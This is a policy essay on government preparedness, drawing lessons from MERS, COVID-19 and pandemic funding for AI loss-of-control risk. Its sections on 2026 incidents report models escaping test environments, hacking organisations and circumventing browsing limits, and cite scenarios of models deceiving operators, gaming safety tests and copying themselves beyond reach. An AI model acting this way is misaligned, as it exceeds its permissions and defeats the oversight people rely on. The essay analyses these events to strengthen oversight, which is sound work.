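Britain also had the chance to learn from MERS. In February 2016 health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England. Participants asked for a briefing on what had happened in South Korea and for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. British officials had much the same information as South Korean ones, but the deaths had happened abroad. Four years later Britain still had no tracing system it could scale up, and its planners still expected a new coronavirus to behave like SARS.

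### What makes a warning useful

Nobody could dispute what had killed the patients in South Korea. The remedies were clear, and the country had a disease agency and a parliament that could carry them out. In 2009 there was hardly any harm to attribute, so the shortage of tracing capacity did not look like a problem.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, examines three international crises for similar conditions: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, cost the National Health Service £92 million and led the UK to centralise its response to cyber crises. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet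 the researchers judged that it produced few if any lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats.

The harm a disaster causes is therefore a poor guide to how much governments will learn from it. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure to learn after COVID-19 to disputes over the virus's origin, political attacks on experts, and the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement power. After the financial crisis, by contrast, every major economy had suffered at once, regulators understood how the damage had spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to respond.

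These three cases give an appraiser some reason to expect that governments would learn less from an AI disaster with a disputed cause than its death toll might suggest. If the developer blamed a user, the user blamed the model, and the United States and China blamed each other, the aftermath would look more like that of COVID-19. But three cases cannot establish a general rule, and WannaCry was unusually easy to learn from because Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack.

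The paper also argues that rapid progress towards global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. This could well be right about politics, but it depends on governments still being able to respond, and an appraiser cannot assume they would be after an unrecoverable loss.

### Whether AI will give a warning

Many people who work on AI safety expect smaller disasters before a catastrophe, especially if AI develops gradually. The researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A slow takeoff would give society time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

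In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) argued that COVID-19 had offered all of these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Institutions had learned from SARS, but some of the lessons did not transfer because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, but most did not use that time. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Krakovna concluded that, without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

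Several commenters on the post disputed the comparison. One argued that institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the relevant decisions stretch over years. They also argued that the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so people could learn from weak systems how to prevent the failure in strong ones. Governments cannot prevent every new virus this way. Another commenter thought that a pandemic resembles fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas everyone would notice AI gradually taking over economic work.

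Krakovna answered that people could notice the economic effects and still miss the danger. If every home had a robot, some people would say that theirs was not trying to take over the world, so the worry must be overblown. But Krakovna was not very confident in the analogy and agreed that a gradual increase in AI's abilities is a reason for optimism. The essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that slow takeoff is probably more likely to end well but is not clearly safer in every respect.

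According to a later comment under Krakovna's post, the UK delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew that early lockdowns work better. But the comment also notes that governments generally moved faster against Omicron, which suggests that institutions improve with practice when the next threat resembles the last.

Practice would help less if a capable system hid its aims. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a scenario in which a model speeds up a company's research tenfold. The model occasionally deceives its operators or tries to hack its data centre for no apparent reason, but otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were planning a deception. The company fears that a careless rival will overtake it, so it uses the model for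 AI research, and progress accelerates beyond anyone's control.

Warning signs appear throughout this story, but each has an innocent explanation, and the final stage happens too fast for a government to react. One commenter on Krakovna's post added that a dangerous AI system could find human allies who would oppose any response, so the argument over each incident might also become partisan.

The disagreement is mostly about how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If both fail for the same reasons, developers can study the causes while mistakes still do little harm. If strong systems fail in new ways, or learn to conceal the old ones, solving a long series of incidents could make people more confident without making them safer. An appraiser can recognize, without settling this question, that smaller incidents are likely but may not be usable warnings.

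### The incidents of 2026

Smaller incidents have now happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also tightened its safety measures but told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach.

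According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the incident prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and the company found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case from January, which the company discovered only in August. In all four, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

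The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own trial. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

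On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on an information-retrieval task found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI blocked the gap at two layers and decided not to restart the training run, whose reward scheme already penalised such escapes. It stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models until 1 October, while ChatGPT stayed available to the public. Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

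On 9 October, Anthropic published its own list of further problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or fee was supposed to protect, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and briefed the White House. It then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

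These events are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that developers will explain every incident away. Both companies gave up some training time after incidents that did little damage. Anthropic also learned from a rival's accident, whereas Britain did not learn from other countries' experience of MERS. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed not only bad configuration but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

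But the September escape came only weeks after OpenAI had announced new protocols to prevent a loss of control during training. Disconnecting a model from the internet closes one escape route but does not change what the model would do if it found another. Detection took 15 minutes in September and about seven months in the January case.

Neither the September pause nor the October report shows how governments would respond to a larger incident. The harm was small, the remedy was easy and obvious, and the companies adopted it voluntarily. No government had to make an unwilling company withdraw a product that hospitals and businesses relied on, or persuade another country to do the same. A serious incident might also involve a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so its developer could not switch it off.

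Government actions in these months are only a rough guide. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic asking it to release its logs and explain when it had learned of the break-ins (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the same office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones. The administration was considering new rules but worried about falling behind China, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

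Governments can move faster than this, and without a disaster. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on a Friday night in June 2026, which led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. The dispute had begun when the White House learned that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Officials already had the legal power to act and recognised the threat. It is not clear that they have such a power, or recognise the threat, when a system escapes its developer's control.

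The small scale of the 2026 incidents could also mislead officials, as the mild pandemic of 2009 did. The harm was minimal partly because the models did not try to do anything worse, so the incidents do not prove that the safeguards work.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A government that cannot count on a warning everyone recognises can decide beforehand what evidence would make it act. Bank regulators already do this. Since the financial crisis, they have scored the largest banks on how much damage each bank's failure would do. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a score above a set threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements, so regulators don't have to wait for a bank to get into trouble.

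An AI trigger should likewise depend on what a system can do, without requiring proof of harm or bad intent. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, evaluators could measure that the model had sped up research tenfold and knew they could no longer detect deception. Either fact could serve as a trigger. A rule that required proof that the model was lying would never have taken effect.

The evidence needed to justify acting can also be weaker than officials usually require. In the earlier example with a $3 trillion loss, the programme is worth buying once the probability of danger passes 0.67% ($20 billion divided by $3 trillion). A government that waited until it was 50% sure of the danger would be waiting for a probability 75 times higher than necessary. Someone who now puts the danger at 0.1% has no reason to buy the programme today, but could agree to buy it if developers reported evidence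 that was about seven times as likely to appear in a dangerous world as in a safe one. People who disagree about the risk may find it easier to agree on such a trigger than on a probability.

Governments have few such triggers. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. They also found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests, and containment might come too late if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

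Even a good warning is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Wasil pointed out that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, told agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities but not what to do if they found any. Wasil contrasted this with pandemics, for which Congress had created a White House office to run drills, sort out which agency does what and advise the president directly. Wasil acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand AI models, and AI threats are more varied.

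Company rules also leave a gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework applies to publicly deployed models and, for some risks, to models the company uses internally. The September escape happened during training. A government trigger tied to a model's release would miss similar events, so the obligation to report should begin before release.

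The British delay over Alpha suggests that officials might also change or ignore a trigger when it is time to act. The plan should therefore name the person who has to act and require anyone who overrides the trigger to give reasons in public. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, subject to judicial limits and scrutiny. Those safeguards matter because a power to close data centres at short notice could be abused.

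### Exercises and emergency plans

Officials in both South Korea and Britain rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak before 2020, so an exercise alone does not prepare a country. The South Koreans already had the legal powers and the test approval procedure and could practise using them, whereas the British exercise produced a list of things to do. After an AI exercise, each missing capability needs an owner and a deadline, and somebody has to check progress a year later.

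A useful exercise could take the September escape and suppose that the monitors miss it, as Anthropic's reviewers missed the January incident for months. By the time anyone notices, the system has copied itself to rented computers, as in the example from Mengesha and colleagues, except that these computers are in another country. Officials would have to find out whom to call there and how long a shutdown would take. Wasil and colleagues found gaps even earlier in the response. In their scenario, worried employees at the company do not know whom in government to contact. The researchers recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' staff, and government auditors based inside the companies, just as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

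Such preparations are cheap compared with the programmes they support. In the example with a $3 trillion loss, each percentage point added to the warning system's reliability is worth about $3 billion to a government that has chosen to wait, far more than most exercises or hotlines would cost.

Some preparations also keep later choices open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if they decide to). Barnett and Scher believe that the present course will probably end in catastrophe and that countries should eventually use the switch. A government that disagrees could still want one, because it would make waiting less dangerous. Diplomats can also draft an agreement to halt development before countries are ready to adopt it. Negotiators had a text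 on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries were willing to adopt it in 2016.

Plans should compare how long a measure takes with how much notice the government can expect. In early 2020 Western countries had about a month, which was enough to order test kits but not to build a vaccine factory. For AI, an official with the legal power could have a data centre disconnected within hours. Passing a law to create that power may take a year, and securing a developer's models against theft could take longer. A government that expects only weeks of notice can wait for a warning before disconnecting data centres, but it has to pass the law and start work on securing models now.

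## Turning an appraisal into lasting funding

A government that starts work now will need money for it every year, and a sound appraisal does not guarantee that money. Some failures before COVID-19 were failures of appraisal, such as the UK's single influenza scenario. In other cases officials identified a problem correctly but too little was done about it. In its 2018/19 risk register, Northern Ireland's health department warned that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. Hallett found that the department had not done enough in response, and a witness blamed a lack of resources. Sir Mark Walport, then the UK's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the national risk assessment did not consistently lead to decisions about prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014.

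### What happened to the 2019 study

President Trump responded to the Council of Economic Advisers' study of influenza vaccines within days of its release by signing *Executive Order 13887* (2019), which aimed to modernise the vaccines. The order created a task force under the health and defence secretaries but allocated no additional money, according to *President Trump issues executive order to improve flu vaccine* (Schumaker, 2019).

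Five months later, the White House's *Protecting our Nation's Health and Wellness* (2020) requested $95 million more for influenza vaccines in the budget for the fiscal year starting in October 2020, along with a 10% cut to the health department as a whole. According to the *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget-In-Brief* from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, the extra resources for pandemic influenza would expand domestic production of vaccines made without eggs and shorten manufacturing times. The Council had valued fast vaccines at $29 billion a year, and the $95 million was about 0.3% of that.

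The same budget, proposed after the coronavirus had reached the United States, would have cut $85 million from the Centers for Disease Control's work on emerging infections and $25 million from its preparedness programme, according to Research!America's *Agencies fighting coronavirus to see cuts under budget request*. Together, these cuts exceeded the increase for influenza vaccines, although the White House also wanted $50 million more for health security abroad.

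Accounts differ on whether the administration ignored the study. The New York Times reported in 2020 that it "went unheeded". On 18 February that year, Tomas Philipson, the Council's acting chairman, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that the coronavirus was not "as big a threat as people make it out to be". According to CNN's *Ex-Trump economist says White House was warned of potential pandemic disaster*, he later stressed that the team had alerted the White House to the danger of a pandemic. But Outside the Beltway's *White House Warned of Pandemic in September?* points out that the study argued for investment in vaccines and did not predict an imminent outbreak. Officials also had epidemiologists who could tell them that the new virus differed from seasonal influenza.

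In an article excerpted in CEI's *The White House Prepared for a Pandemic*, contributors to the study said that the administration applied the study's lessons about partnerships with manufacturers when it began investing in COVID-19 vaccines on 30 March 2020. That effort became Operation Warp Speed. Their claim is plausible, but they had an interest in defending the study's influence, and the government had been using such partnerships since a 2006 law. Warp Speed also began after the pandemic had started, when building vaccine capacity is worth far less than building it beforehand.

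The study may have made a small response easier because it never estimated what enough fast capacity would cost. A budget official who agreed with all of it would still not have known how much money to request. An appraisal of AI measures should therefore include the cost, the department that would spend the money and when spending must begin.

### One department for a risk to the whole state

The UK assigns each national risk to a lead government department, which assesses it and plans for it. The health department was responsible for pandemics. Hallett concluded that this model was fundamentally unsuited to an emergency that involves the whole of government. The health department could not settle disagreements with the other departments it depended on. For example, it would have needed the Home Office to build facilities for health checks at the border, and the Treasury might reasonably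 have objected to the cost of income support for people told to stay at home.

A committee of ministers could have done so. From 2010 the National Security Council had a sub-committee for civil emergencies, which Sir Oliver Letwin chaired when the prime minister was absent. It last met in February 2017, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019. No ministerial group was then overseeing preparation across departments.

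Hallett also found too little connection between assessing the pandemic risk and planning for it. Officials estimated how many people would die without working out which tests, laboratories and trained staff could reduce the number. She recommended using the risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needs, then reassessing the risk based on the capabilities it has. A country that can trace infections on a large scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus than one that cannot.

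Hallett wanted the government to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies of this kind and put the Cabinet Office in charge. *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that ministers refused in January 2025. They offered the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside the lead department. In a parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government agreed that the centre must play a lead role in a pandemic, but argued that departments with day-to-day responsibility have the best understanding and relationships for smaller emergencies. Hallett asked for more detail on how the Cabinet Office would strengthen its leadership in her *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). The Cabinet Office report of July 2026 still describes the lead-department model as providing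 "a clear line of accountability".

The government's argument works well for floods, where one department has the engineers and knows the local agencies, but less well for a new kind of crisis. A 2022 internal review quoted by Hallett found that the approach "can stall" when a crisis does not fit a single department, because departments are sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and the Cabinet Office is sometimes reluctant to give it up. A rogue AI system would be this kind of crisis. The UK Government's central plans for catastrophic risks now divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department, which should help with risks already on the list.

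### Panic and neglect

Governments tend to spend heavily on preparedness just after an outbreak and then let the work lapse, a pattern public health specialists call the cycle of panic and neglect. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues find in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that the cycle has continued after COVID-19. They had expected tight budgets and officials who underestimate the risk, but the pandemic also brought public fatigue and active resistance to health measures. As a result, preparedness has in some ways become harder to fund, even though the pandemic should have shown the need for it.

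The funding requests after COVID-19 were large. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness needed $31.1 billion a year. A panel for the G20 group of large economies proposed $171 billion over five years, and the consultancy McKinsey proposed $357 billion over ten.

Far less money followed than the appraisals called for. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had identified a yearly shortfall of $10.5 billion, but the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare, had awarded only $885 million by the end of its second round of grants in 2024. The US health department (HHS) requested $20 billion over five years for preparedness and biodefence in its 2024 budget, but Congress did not provide it. In August 2025 the department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million,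 although mRNA had been among the fastest ways to make a COVID-19 vaccine.

Funding has not collapsed everywhere. Aid for infectious disease control rose by $500 million in 2022, and the UK has since held its largest pandemic exercise and published a new preparedness strategy in March 2026. But the Cabinet Office was aiming to publish its report on the exercise in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise, although Hallett had recommended publication within three months.

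### Whether the requests were well founded

Some of the reluctance to pay may have been justified. *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness*, a University of Leeds report by Brown, Bell and colleagues (2024), examined the documents behind the requests and found poor monitoring of existing spending and no consistent definition of preparedness. The documents also relied heavily on one another, which gave the false impression that several teams had checked the figures.

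The three requests look very different, but they come to $31.1 billion, $34.2 billion and $35.7 billion a year. This close agreement is much weaker confirmation if the later reports drew on the earlier ones. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe pose the same problem, because one review can cite another that cites the original survey. An appraiser should trace each figure back to the people who first estimated it and count it only once.

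The Leeds researchers also object that the claimed returns don't account for what else the money could buy. The requests equal 25% to 55% of all international health aid. Aid for basic health care fell by about a third between 2019 and 2020, from $3.4 billion to $2.3 billion, while donors increased spending on COVID-19.

How strong this objection is depends on who pays. Sharma and colleagues report modelling in which pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year over the long run. If $31.1 billion a year prevented 5% of those deaths, each life saved would cost about $250,000. That is good value whether a life is valued at about $10 million, as in the United States, or at the worldwide average of $1.3 million. But an aid agency that could otherwise save a life for $5,000 with mosquito nets would give up 50 lives for each one it saved. The calculation leaves out the economic damage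 pandemics do, and including it would favour preparedness, but a gap of that size is a good reason not to take the money from basic health care.

The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that has campaigned against lockdowns, funded the Leeds research. The funding is relevant, but it does not make the criticism wrong. Sharma and colleagues, who want more spending on preparedness, also acknowledge that economic evaluations remain limited.

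The Leeds report advises governments not to rush into new pandemic initiatives until the costs and returns have been properly assessed, which is too strict as a rule for every measure. Using Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of $712 billion a year in pandemic losses, a $31.1 billion programme would break even if it prevented about 4% of them. Weak costings for a whole programme are a reason to appraise its parts separately and start with those that pass even under pessimistic assumptions, as the vaccine factories do.

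### How readiness scores misled

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking as evidence that the United States was ready. Both countries later had far more COVID-19 deaths per head than New Zealand, which had ranked 35th.

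The index's researchers had warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40. A high rank mostly meant that other countries had done less. The researchers also relied on public information, so they could confirm that a country had a plan or a laboratory network more easily than they could judge how well it would work in a crisis. An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. The United States ranked 175th for access to health care, which strongly affects whether sick people see a doctor.

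Governments can mislead themselves in the same way. The Welsh Government's risk scores suggested it had become better at limiting the effects of a pandemic. Its most senior official, Dr Andrew Goodall, told Hallett's Inquiry that the risks had been too general and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

An AI readiness index built on public documents would probably give countries points for testing institutes, national strategies, safety laws and companies' published frameworks. Britain and the United States could easily rank near the top again even if no official had the power to shut down a model running on rented computers, or if the person with that power could not be reached at the weekend. AI models' high scores on safety tests could be equally misleading if the models had learned to recognise the tests.

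A better measure would test how the system works in practice. Officials could hold an unannounced exercise and time how long it takes to get a cloud company to disconnect a model. Outside testers could simulate escapes by a model and count how many the monitors catch. The results would be less flattering and harder to compare between countries, but they would show ministers what to fix.

### Who pays for AI risk, and who owns it

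The main public bodies that test advanced AI are small. The UK government gave the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute put its annual funding at £66 million in 2025. In March 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together, the £66 million and $10 million come to just under $100 million, about a tenth of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley would have the United States alone spend on AI safety and governance. Both governments also fund AI safety research in other ways, so this comparison understates their total spending.

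The budget is so small that almost any plausible estimate of the danger would justify more money, provided the work is effective. Keeping both the money and the purpose is harder. The institute and the center each had "AI Safety" in their names until their governments renamed them in 2025. The institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities, but a body whose purpose depends on ministers' current priorities can lose a function without being formally closed.

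Several British government departments share responsibility for AI risk. The science department runs the institute and the AI risk register, the Cabinet Office runs the national risk assessment, and other departments would have to respond to many of the attacks that AI could make easier. The science department must also help the AI industry grow, so the government's main experts on the danger work for a department with reasons to play it down. They may well resist that pressure, but the arrangement is poorly suited to a risk that might require the government to halt a profitable product.

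The Cabinet Office report of July 2026 discusses AI in a paragraph on the country's longer-term challenges. The paragraph mentions the economy, jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes, but not loss of control. It says the government will "continue to explore the challenges these evolving risks could present", without naming a department, a sum or a date.

Four months later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office moved ownership closer to the centre of government by announcing that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. This is close to what Hallett recommended for whole-system emergencies. David Cameron, who set up the earlier sub-committee on emergencies as prime minister, told her Inquiry that only a prime minister can put the full weight of government behind a decision. But that sub-committee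 stopped meeting within a year of his departure, and a later prime minister could let the AI committee lapse too.

The American arrangement also depends heavily on the president. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, because the government has also used export controls and requests to companies to restrict models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

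Early access could be very valuable because thirty days is long enough to find some dangerous capabilities before the public can use them, and the government does not have to wait for Congress. But a future president could revoke the order, as happened to the 2023 order on AI. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the testers have enough staff, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. Publishing some of the details could help attackers, but publishing the number of models tested and the testing budget would not.

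### Protecting a programme from neglect

An appraisal usually assumes that a programme will continue until it is needed. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year and the discount rate is 4%. In the earlier formula for a loss that can happen only once, the value of being prepared for the next pandemic is proportional to *p*/(*r* + *p*). If ministers also have a probability *q* of cancelling the programme at each annual budget, the value becomes approximately proportional to

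*p*/(*r* + *p* + *q*).

A programme with a 10% chance of cancellation at each annual budget is worth a third as much as one that nobody cancels, and has only a 35% chance of surviving ten budgets. If ministers instead reviewed it every five years, with the same 10% chance of cancellation each time, it would keep about three-quarters of its full value. An appraiser who assumes permanent funding for a programme funded annually may therefore overstate its benefits threefold, and longer budget periods can add more value than a modest increase in spending.

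Budgets of this length have some precedent. In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, so that companies developing drugs against biological attacks could expect a buyer. Congress later moved some of the money to other uses. But a long budget can lock in a mistake, which is a concern in AI because a testing method may be obsolete within a year. A government could guarantee the institute's total budget for five years and leave it free to change what it tests.

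Legal duties can also help, but only if somebody enforces them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 required emergency services and local authorities to prepare for emergencies. By the time of COVID-19, public health specialists widely considered the legislation and its guidance outdated, and the government did not use the Act during the pandemic. For AI, laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 place duties on developers but do not oblige a government to employ anyone capable of checking what developers report. A British AI law could impose that obligation, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first.

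Independent audit is probably the most useful protection for its cost. Hallett's most important recommendation was a statutory body to assess the country's preparedness and advise on the capabilities it needs. Ministers accepted the need for independent advice but did not commit to the body. The Cabinet Office instead plans panels of outside experts, which it piloted in December 2025. The panels could provide much of the same scrutiny, but the government chooses them and can stop convening them. It will also draw their subjects from the national risk assessment, which has no separate entry for loss of control.

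The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include a simpler check that could begin without a new institution. At least every three years, each government would have to publish a report to its legislature with a cost-benefit analysis comparing accepting each major risk with acting to reduce it. The report would also list the recommendations the government had received, say which it had rejected and describe progress on the rest. The American study of 2019 was also public, but nobody was required to respond to it. Under this rule, a minister who decided against funding a way to shut down dangerous AI systems would have to publish that decision alongside the estimated cost of not having one.

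Measures with everyday uses are easier to keep funded because people would notice if they disappeared. Sharma and colleagues recommend investing in infrastructure such as ventilation, which reduces ordinary infections between pandemics. Better computer security at AI companies likewise protects against common thieves as well as hostile states trying to steal a model. An emergency team for loss of control over an AI has no everyday use and may go years without a case, so it needs a guaranteed budget and outside audits more than the security work does.
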